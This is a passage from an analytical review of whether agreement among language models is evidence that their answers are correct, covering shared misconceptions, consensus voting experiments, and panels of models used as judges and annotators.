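When Koopman and Zuccon simply asked whether each psychological myth was true, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8 per cent, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 per cent and GPT-4o accepted 24 per cent. In two sets of results from people, the figures were 51 and 63 per cent. The paper doesn't report whether the models accepted the same myths, but 8 per cent of 50 is four, so all four models can have accepted at most four of the same myths. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could have had as many as 11 in common. Some items are debatable, such as "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people", and a model that accepts one of these is not clearly wrong.

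In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that models were wrong more often than people. They gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025. They reported error rates of 36.2 per cent for the people and 41.6 to 48.7 per cent for the models. However, their results for individual statements imply that the people were wrong only about 24 per cent of the time, so the comparison is hard to trust. They published no results for individual statements for the models, so the three models may have made quite different errors despite their similar error rates.

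Exam questions provide better evidence about which wrong answers models choose. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. When Llama and Qwen models of various sizes were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer about 49 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from choosing randomly among the wrong options.

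These figures suggest how often tempting options could make even unrelated models choose the same wrong answer. Suppose that two such models, when wrong, choose the students' favourite wrong answer 55 per cent of the time, the next most popular 31 per cent and the least popular 14 per cent. They will match on 0.55² + 0.31² + 0.14², or about 42 per cent, of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33 per cent if they picked wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found a higher average, about 60 per cent, on other four-option questions. Answers that also tempt people may therefore account for some of the agreement above the random rate, but perhaps not all of it. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and some questions tempt people much more than others.

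Asking each model the same question repeatedly would not expose many of these errors. On the science questions where gpt-4.1 and the Claude models gave the same wrong answer, Ding found that each model's answers were also consistent across repeated samples, with average agreement of about 0.85 for gpt-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude.

### When a popular answer is likely to be true

Most widely held beliefs are true. Nearly everyone believes that ice melts in a warm room and that Paris is in France, and nobody writes about these beliefs because they are not in dispute. People can check many everyday beliefs for themselves, and mistakes about practical matters tend to have bad consequences for them. False popular beliefs attract attention because they are exceptions. TruthfulQA can't show how common they are, because it consists of questions chosen because people get them wrong.

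Popularity is especially good evidence when wrong answers have no common source. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared academic references from several language models, which often invent them. When three or more models gave the same reference, it matched a real publication 95.6 per cent of the time, 5.8 times the rate for a single model. Models can learn a well-known paper's title from the many bibliographies that list it, but two models are unlikely to invent the same title. Agreement is therefore evidence that the paper exists, but not that it is right or supports the user's claim.

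A popular belief that someone has reason to ask about is less likely to be true than popular beliefs in general. Suppose that 98 per cent of 10,000 popular beliefs are true, and that a panel of models repeats all of them. The panel is right about 9,800. But if users ask about all 200 false beliefs and only a tenth of the true ones, the panel will be right on 980 of 1,180 questions, or 83 per cent.

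Popularity also fails as evidence when writers copy a claim without checking it, as they did with the claim about the Great Wall. The experiments with one false rule in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* showed that pretraining doesn't reliably remove an error that all the copies share.

Models can also agree on outdated facts, because there can be more text from before a change than from after it. If a country repealed a law last year, decades of articles may still describe it as in force, and models with similar cutoff dates would agree on the old rule. *Truth Knows No Language* suggests that current models do better on universal topics than on questions that depend on time or context.

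National law varies by country and changes over time, so text about other countries' laws or outdated rules may mislead a model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models without internet access. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The study doesn't separate outdated rules from other errors.

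Specialists and the public can also disagree about a subject that the public writes far more about. Many people use "schizophrenic" to mean having two personalities, although psychiatrists do not. Counting documents would favour the public's meaning. Developers can give specialist sources more weight or hire specialists to check answers, but they are most likely to do so for errors they already know about. If developers correct the same famous myths, their models can agree on the truth about those myths while still sharing more obscure errors.

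### Factual, contested and evaluative questions

Agreement among models can show different things depending on whether a question is factual, contested or evaluative. A factual question, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, has an answer that someone can establish. Agreement on an answer is evidence for it to the extent that the models would have answered differently if it were false. Even on factual questions, models may share a convention rather than a belief. On one chemistry question in a study by Liu, four models all gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The answer key has 11.44 kilojoules per gram, the same quantity in different units. Liu counts this as a shared error, but the models agreed on units, not on a false claim about chemistry.

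A contested question has a correct answer, but the evidence doesn't settle it and specialists disagree, as economists do about how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment. If somewhat more of the research favours one answer, five models that each give their most probable answer may all choose that one. Their agreement would hide the dispute among economists and show little more than which answer has more research behind it. Asking each model for a probability would be more informative than asking it to choose.

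An evaluative question asks what is good or right, such as whether it is wrong to lie to protect a friend. If five models answer yes, they have probably learned similar values from the same writing and from developers with similar guidelines. For their agreement to be evidence that such a lie is wrong, the question must have a correct answer, and the models must have been likely to answer differently if that answer were different. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. Even if they do, it is unclear how those answers would have influenced what people wrote. Models trained on the writing of a society that accepted slavery would presumably have agreed that slavery was permissible.

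Agreement among models is more relevant under some theories of value. If what is right in a community depends on what its members accept, then agreement among models may be evidence of what is right there, provided the models represent those members. On another theory, the right answer is the one that informed and impartial people would reach after reflection. Agreement is then evidence only if training leads models towards the results of such reflection rather than towards common first reactions. On both theories, the models' agreement matters only as an estimate of what people accept or would accept.

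### Comparisons with national opinion

Researchers can use surveys to test whether models represent a community's views. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of Americans in 60 demographic groups. The models differed from these groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models trained on human preferences leaned left, and models represented people over 65 especially poorly.

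Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). By default, their model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from a particular country, the model gave answers closer to opinion there, although some of these answers relied on stereotypes. Translating the question into another language did not reliably make the model's answers most similar to those of that language's speakers.

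Qu and Wang (2024) used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality. They found that ChatGPT simulated opinion in Western, English-speaking nations better than elsewhere, according to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026). That paper also describes work showing that models' survey answers can change significantly when the question or answer options are reworded. If several models agree on a value judgment under only one wording, their agreement is weak evidence even about the values they have learned.

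The survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 people in each (*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, 2025). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses 101 of its questions to test whether naming a country brings the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B closer to that country's, in seven languages. Naming a country turns an evaluative question, such as whether divorce is justifiable, into a factual one, such as what share of Egyptians consider it justifiable, for which the survey provides the ground truth. Even if models agreed on the correct figure for Egypt, their agreement would not be evidence about whether divorce is justifiable.

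If a model's answer to a factual question changes in translation, at least one version is wrong, unless the translation changed the question, whereas a value judgment that changes with the language may simply reflect an attempt to suit the likely reader. *KatotohananQA* (2025) translated TruthfulQA into Filipino and found a significant difference in truthfulness between English and Filipino across seven models from four companies. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were more robust than older OpenAI models. *Truth Knows No Language*, which covered English, Spanish, Basque, Catalan and Galician, found a smaller gap between languages than expected.

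### Similar answers where none is correct

Models also agree on requests that have many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. In its main comparison, 25 models each answered 100 of these requests, 50 times per request. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between two different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

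Some answers even shared wording. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the similarity scores are less striking than they look. *Artificial Hivemind* compares them with scores for unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic, format and tone. Some excess similarity remains, since pairs of answers to the same request in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret.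 The 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 models if the models' answers were completely mixed, and from one if each model's answers were entirely distinct.

In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect people's answers for comparison, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Truth can't explain this convergence, because no motto or metaphor is the correct one. The cause could be shared pretraining text, text written by other models, or post-training. *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't establish which, but it provides some evidence that post-training could contribute. In the study, 25 people rated each answer, and the reward models used in post-training matched the average human rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A language model trained with a reward model that favours one of several equally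 good answers would learn to repeat that answer.

These findings don't settle why models agree on facts. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors that avoided the obvious choice, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The models had other good metaphors to choose from, but gold has only one correct melting point, so models could agree on 1,064 °C even if they had no tendency to write alike.

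## How often agreed answers are right

Researchers can measure how often the consensus answer is right by using questions with known answers. Two preprints from 2026 did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues concluded that combining models' answers does not reliably improve accuracy unless something outside the models can check the answers. Liu concluded that agreement between models from different developers identifies correct answers better than self-consistency does, even without an outside check.

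### Two experiments with opposite results

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave five open models, ranging from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, 335 questions that each had two possible answers. Of these, 35 were yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The rest came in three sets of 100, on general facts, common sense, and events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times, for a total of 125 votes per question.

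Researchers compared five ways of combining the models' votes. One was a simple majority, and three favoured answers that the models gave with high stated confidence or predicted would be popular. The fifth was the "surprisingly popular" rule, which chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose that 80 per cent of people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expect 95 per cent of people to say so. The other 20 per cent know that the capital is Harrisburg, and expect 80 per cent to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is then 92 per cent, but it gets 80 per cent of the votes, so the rule correctly chooses Harrisburg. The rule needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong.

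None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the surprisingly popular rule did so badly that the opposite of its choice would have been right 80 per cent of the time. An appendix to the paper contradicts the main text by claiming large gains from the rule on the same questions. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct.

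The table shows how often two of the models were right with one answer and with the majority of their own 25 answers.

| Questions | gpt-oss-20b, one answer | gpt-oss-20b, majority | Qwen3-235B, one answer | Qwen3-235B, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.1% | 11.7% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| General facts | 74.0% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Common sense | 62.5% | 38.9% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
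| Future events | 50.1% | 49.3% | 51.8% | 52.1% |

The drop from 62.5 to 38.9 per cent on common sense is suspicious, and two other models show similar drops. A drop that large could happen only if the right answer still got at least 39 per cent of the votes, on average, when the majority was wrong. Votes that close should often come out differently when repeated. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, the majority answer to these questions changed in only 1.5 per cent of cases. They don't explain the drop, and a scoring problem seems more likely than a real effect of voting.

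Liu used four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. For self-consistency, Liu chose the most frequent answer. For the panel method, the other three models each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and Liu chose the solution whose answer matched the most panel answers.

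| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Panel | At least one of the 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

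The first five tests cover mathematics. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems, but it was statistically significant, and the gain was the same size when DeepSeek, rather than Qwen, generated the solutions. The gain on GPQA was not statistically significant with Qwen's solutions.

Part of the panel's advantage probably comes from consulting better models. When all four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their consensus answer was right 70 per cent of the time. Leaving out Claude or Kimi lowered this to 50 per cent, while leaving out Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77 per cent. To separate agreement from ability, Liu also compared groups of different models with repeated samples from each model, at the same average accuracy. The mixed groups did clearly better only on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, where the gain was 12.5 to 16.7 points. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, it was at most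 3.6 points.

### Why the results differ

The answer format accounts for much of the conflict. Two-option questions are the least favourable setting for treating agreement as evidence, because any two wrong answers must match, though Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider them the most favourable setting for voting. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong answers can differ. When the same researchers sampled AIME answers, the most common wrong answer made up only 20 to 63 per cent of the wrong ones, depending on the model.

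The difficulty of the questions also matters. The models' forecasts were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Voting amplifies any tendency to choose the right answer, and these models apparently had none, so the forecasts are little evidence of whether agreement is informative when models do better than chance.

On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy fell to between 10 and 28 per cent for single answers, far below the 50 per cent that coin-tossing would give. The exam excludes questions that leading models of the time could answer, which helps to explain this. If several models all miss a yes-or-no question, they have all given the same wrong answer. The screening therefore collects questions on which models agree and are wrong, much as TruthfulQA collects questions that people get wrong. Even so, the five models in the experiment repeated the errors of the models used for screening,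 which is evidence of shared errors or of misleading questions. But the result cannot show how often a consensus answer is wrong on questions that were not selected in this way.

The 125 votes also carried far less information than 125 independent votes would have. Across all the questions, a model's majority answer changed between the two sampling temperatures only 2.9 per cent of the time, so a model's other 24 votes added little to its first. The prompts asked for just "yes" or "no", whereas Liu told each model to write out numbered steps. If working through a problem leads models to the right answer and allows their mistakes to differ, one-word replies lose both benefits.

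### Whether mathematics needs a checker

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting works in mathematics because an external checker can discard wrong answers, and that agreement itself doesn't signal truth.

The paper's own data count against this. Each model answered each of 128 competition-style problems from the MATH collection 200 times. Its most frequent answer was right on between 74.2 and 96.1 per cent of the problems, depending on the model, and no checker helped to choose it. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of single answers on these problems, so the data don't show how much choosing the most frequent answer improved accuracy.

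In Liu's experiment, the answer key served only to score the chosen solutions, and the panel still chose better than self-consistency did. The panel also matched or beat four models trained to grade solutions. On MATH-500 the panel chose correctly on 96.6 per cent of problems and the graders on 92.8 to 95.6 per cent, although the panel's lead over the best grader was not significant. Voting does not involve checking the answers, even though mathematical answers are usually easy to check.

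Unlike a vote, a checker can still find a correct answer that only one sample contains. Models share errors in mathematics too. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study, when more than one model missed a MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. Checkable answers may also help indirectly, because developers can use them to train models accurate enough for the majority to be right.

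### Liu's low scores

Some of Liu's accuracies are suspiciously low. The four-model panel scored 45.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85 per cent alone on 200 questions from the same test. The panel scored 36.9 per cent on GPQA, while Chen's models, many of them weaker, averaged 66 per cent when given the answer options and 51 per cent without them.

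Liu doesn't discuss the gap, but the paper suggests some possible causes. Its prompt has a space for the problem but none for the answer options, so the models may never have seen the options. Liu states that the grader compared option letters, yet the paper's examples of shared errors on GPQA are written answers. Liu also reports that two of the six unanimous errors were correct answers in a different form, such as "1, 2, and 4" where the key had "1, 2, 4". A grader that strict would mark other correct answers wrong too, and would count models as disagreeing when they had worded the same answer differently. Faults in grading software can have large effects. After Chen corrected a faulty program that extracted answers, one model's score changed by 26 points.

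Missing answer options can't explain the low scores on AIME, which isn't multiple-choice. A limit on how long the models could reason might explain them, but that is a guess.

The comparison between the panel and self-consistency is less vulnerable to grading errors, because the same grader scored both. The shared-error floor is more doubtful. Liu measured it at 14.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro and says that having ten options forces models that are wrong to choose the same answer. But four models picking at random among nine wrong options would all choose the same one only once in 729 questions. Tempting wrong options would raise that rate. So would a grader that marked correct answers wrong, in which case the true floor could be well below 14.3 per cent.

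### Agreement within one model

Ding tested whether a model is more likely to be right when its own answers agree, which is a narrower question. In the main study, 53 people on a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's gpt-4.1, sampling 50 at a time on questions from the GPQA and AIME tests. Agreement was positively but not strongly correlated with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test. The correlations, given earlier, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

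The largest model was the most consistent on GPQA, but its consistency was among the least informative about whether its answers were right. Its samples agreed strongly (at least 80 per cent gave the same answer) in 77 per cent of cases. The majority answer was right in 52 per cent of those cases, compared with 48 per cent overall. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini did better when told to reason step by step. Its majority answers were right 58 per cent of the time overall and 72 per cent of the time when agreement was strong.

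Some of this consistency was in the option letter chosen rather than the content of the answer. When Ding reordered the options, gpt-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56 per cent of questions, and gpt-4.1-mini's for 35 per cent.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data to find out why samples agree on wrong answers. For each question, they estimated how likely the model was to give each wrong answer, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. The simulations reproduced 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement on wrong answers in GPQA, and 59 to 78 per cent in AIME. Most of the agreement can therefore be explained by the model giving one wrong answer to a question more often than the others, and more sampling will only reinforce that answer. They also paired correct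 majority answers with wrong ones at random, and found that the correct answer had more agreement in 61 to 85 per cent of pairs. If agreement carried no information about correctness, the figure would be 50 per cent.

Ding's separate comparison between companies was much smaller, with ten samples per question from each of three Claude models. The pattern within each Claude model was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but when its samples strongly agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 36 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6.

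Ding's counts also give a rough idea of how often the answers that gpt-4.1 and Claude shared were right. Claude's majority answer matched gpt-4.1's on 22 to 29 of 46 questions, depending on the Claude model. Six of the answers that gpt-4.1 shared with Opus were wrong, so 73 to 79 per cent were right. Ten were wrong for each of Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, so 55 to 66 per cent were right. gpt-4.1 alone was right on about 48 per cent of GPQA questions. Agreement with another company's model therefore seems to have been better evidence that an answer was right than gpt-4.1's agreement with itself, though the samples are tiny and the Claude models were more accurate than gpt-4.1 anyway.

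### Losing to the best model

Studies often judge a panel of models by whether its consensus answer is right more often than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of 305 four-option questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 per cent. The paper concludes that majority voting does not help because the models get the same questions wrong.

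Shared errors made the panel's majority much less accurate. The panel's members averaged 74.6 per cent, and 15 independent models of that accuracy would have had a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. The actual majority was still ten percentage points more accurate than the average member and beat 11 of the 15 models. Someone who didn't know which models were good at Colombian law would have done better following the majority than picking a model at random.

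The paper also notes that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and infers that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is very weak evidence for this, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Chen uses the same kind of count to set an upper limit on how accurate combined models can be. A vote, or any other method that returns one of the models' answers, cannot get a question right if every model gets it wrong. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so the limit was 94.8 per cent. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent.

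The error correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this ceiling. Suppose two panels, each of three models A, B and C, answer yes-or-no questions of four equally common types.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Ceiling | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | All wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Only C wrong | 75% | 75% |
| Second panel | All right | Only A right | Only B right | Only C right | 100% | 25% |

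In both panels, every model is right half the time, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were unrelated. But the panels differ in their ceiling, which is the accuracy of someone who always knows which model to believe. A majority vote is far less accurate in the panel with the higher ceiling, so the ceiling doesn't show how well a vote will do. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, less than half the actual rate.

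Lucky guesses affect Chen's figures too. With GPQA's answer options shown, at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 questions correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 questions and had five language models grade the written answers. On ten of these questions, every model failed. Chen concludes that the format causes joint failure, but multiple choice may only hide it, because at least one of dozens of models will nearly always guess the right option.

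In Chen's experiments, a majority vote was also usually less accurate than the group's best model. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, it was on average 10 points less accurate on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix of tests. Groups of similarly accurate models did better, beating three samples from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

A panel can provide useful evidence even when its majority is less accurate than its best member. In an earlier example, an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time was more accurate alone than the majority vote of a panel that also included two independent advisers, each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right together on 32.4 per cent of yes-or-no questions and wrong together on 1.6 per cent. When they are unanimous, they are therefore right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent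 for the best adviser alone. Someone who follows the best adviser can still use the other two to decide when to be more confident.

### Where agreement has earned trust

A user deciding whether to believe an agreed answer needs to know how often unanimous answers are right. Liu reports this figure for the four-model panel when it answered directly.

| Test | Panel right overall | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers right | Shared-error floor |
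|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Mathematics has the best record. All 16 unanimous answers on AIME were correct, but 16 is too few to rule out a true error rate as high as 17 per cent. MATH-500 is firmer evidence, with two errors in 425 unanimous answers. Unanimity was less reliable on the harder mathematics problems in OlympiadBench, where the floor was higher than on GPQA. GPQA's floor is low partly because the models were seldom unanimous there. When they were, nearly a quarter of their answers were marked wrong, including the two that Liu considers correct.

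Programs can agree in what they do even if their code differs. For each of 164 programming tasks, Liu ran the four models' programs on the same inputs and compared their outputs. The chosen program passed separate tests on 95.2 per cent of the 147 tasks where all four programs behaved identically, and on 52.9 per cent of the other 17.

Agreement was also a reliable sign of a correct answer on Colombian law, despite what *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes about voting. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95 per cent of the time. The five questions they all got wrong were unusual. According to the paper, one depended on a document that the models hadn't been given, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed doctrine, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option.

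Agreed answers have a much weaker record on graduate-level science and on hard medical questions, where most unanimous answers in one study were wrong. The models showed no skill at forecasting, so their agreement on a forecast was not evidence that it was right. Most of the favourable results, and some of the unfavourable ones, also come from single-author preprints by Liu, Ding and Chen. Liu's tests on science and general knowledge in particular need repeating with the answer options shown and a more forgiving grader.

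Deciding which problems need more answers is a less demanding use of agreement. Liu first asked two models and consulted two others only if they disagreed. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as always asking all four, and took an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. Ding found that stopping once a model's samples agreed reduced the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate. The samples often agreed on the remaining wrong answers, so the extra 30 would rarely have exposed them.

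## Panels of models as judges and annotators

In the experiments described so far, each model on a panel answered the question itself. Developers also ask models to mark answers right or wrong, choose the better of two responses, or label documents. They use these judgments to compare systems, annotate data, and provide rewards for training other models.

When a model judging an answer has a reference answer, it only has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Without one, it has to rely on what it learned in training, so it may accept a mistake it would have made itself.

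### The proposal for a jury

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large model as judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Each model scored the responses separately. The panel decided right-or-wrong verdicts by vote and averaged scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

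They expected a panel to be less biased because a single judge tends to favour its own outputs, and on a panel, models from other companies can outvote it. They also pointed out that researchers already pool several people's ratings to even out individual biases and mistakes.

Cohen's kappa measured the judges' agreement with human raters. It is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each label.

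On three sets of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human raters was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. The best single member scored 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87, so the panel's main advantage was that nobody had to pick the best member in advance. The panel also judged different models more evenly. On harder questions, the gap between its accuracy estimates and the human raters' had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

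GPT-4 scored low partly because of its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The judges had reference answers for all the factual questions, so these results don't show how well a panel does when it must rely on its own knowledge. In a separate test without reference answers, the panel's ranking of chatbots correlated at 0.92 with the public's ranking, compared with 0.88 for its best members.

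### Later tests of the panel

Kohli gave nine judges four tasks without reference answers, and compared their majority verdict with the best single judge.

| Task | Panel right | Best judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Likelier of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

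The panel was still more accurate than its average member, which was right about 67.5 per cent of the time on MNLI. Finding out which judge is best requires labelled examples.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

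*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, gives a more favourable result. Its panel of 21 judges, some from the same model family with different prompts, outperformed every one of its members. This was despite the judges' errors being correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the panel being equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Averaging can remove only the part of the judges' errors that they do not share. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much error remains on three language tasks for which 100 people had labelled every item. If 32 judges had unrelated errors, the variance of their average error would be about 3 per cent of the variance of a single judge's error. The measured figure was 34 to 44 per cent.

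They also compared how the models and the 100 people split their votes among the labels. The 32 models matched the people's split about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would, and the researchers project that adding more similar models, however many, would hardly improve this. Models that always give the most popular label do poorly on this comparison. If people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three labels, a panel that always chose the most popular one would match that split only about as well as two people would, even though its majority vote would always agree with theirs. The result therefore matters most to someone who wants to know how divided people are.

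The most accurate models did not make the best panels. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. The replacements made the panel's errors more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so part of the gain may be luck.

### How a shared mistake earns a good mark

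Suppose that a researcher has no answer key and uses a judge's own answers instead. A model gets a mark whenever it agrees with the judge, so it gains marks for wrong answers that they share and loses marks for right answers that the judge got wrong:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

In the following example, a judge that is right on 80 of 100 questions scores two models.

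| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it really gets right | 60 | 95 |
| Both it and the judge are right | 55 | 80 |
| Both are wrong with the same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Questions the judge marks right | 64 | 83 |

The judge shrinks the gap between the two models from 35 points to 19. With four options per question, the weaker model would have got about 51 marks instead of 64 if its mistakes had been unrelated to the judge's. The same arithmetic applies to a panel's consensus answer, so a panel gives fairer marks than the single judge only if its consensus is more accurate or shares fewer mistakes with the models it scores.

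When Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge on one of their leaderboards, each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. But these judges never read the other models' answers. A judge that reads an answer and the reasoning behind it may notice a mistake it would have made itself, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

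Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without a reference answer. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each judge's similarity to each model with CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of agreement. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent.

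Better models tend to be more similar to a good judge, and they also deserve higher marks. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly similarity and marks are associated after accounting for accuracy. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. Judges thus seem to give models similar to themselves higher marks than accuracy justifies, although the control is imperfect because it used accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not on the written answers the judges marked.

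Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. A judge that has learned the same falsehood as the model it is marking will accept the falsehood as correct, so the bias can arise even if the judge has no preference for models like itself.

### Consistent labels and correct ones

Researchers who study measurement distinguish reliability from validity. Judges are reliable if they give consistent results, and their results are valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. If several judges are asked to rate the quality of essays but all simply reward length, they will agree closely, so their ratings will be reliable but will still be a poor measure of quality.

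*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) reported that models agreed with one another much more than with people about why pupils had gone wrong in an online mathematics lesson. The possible labels were uncertainty, using numbers from another problem, choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, a procedural slip, and "not applicable" for transcripts with too little information.

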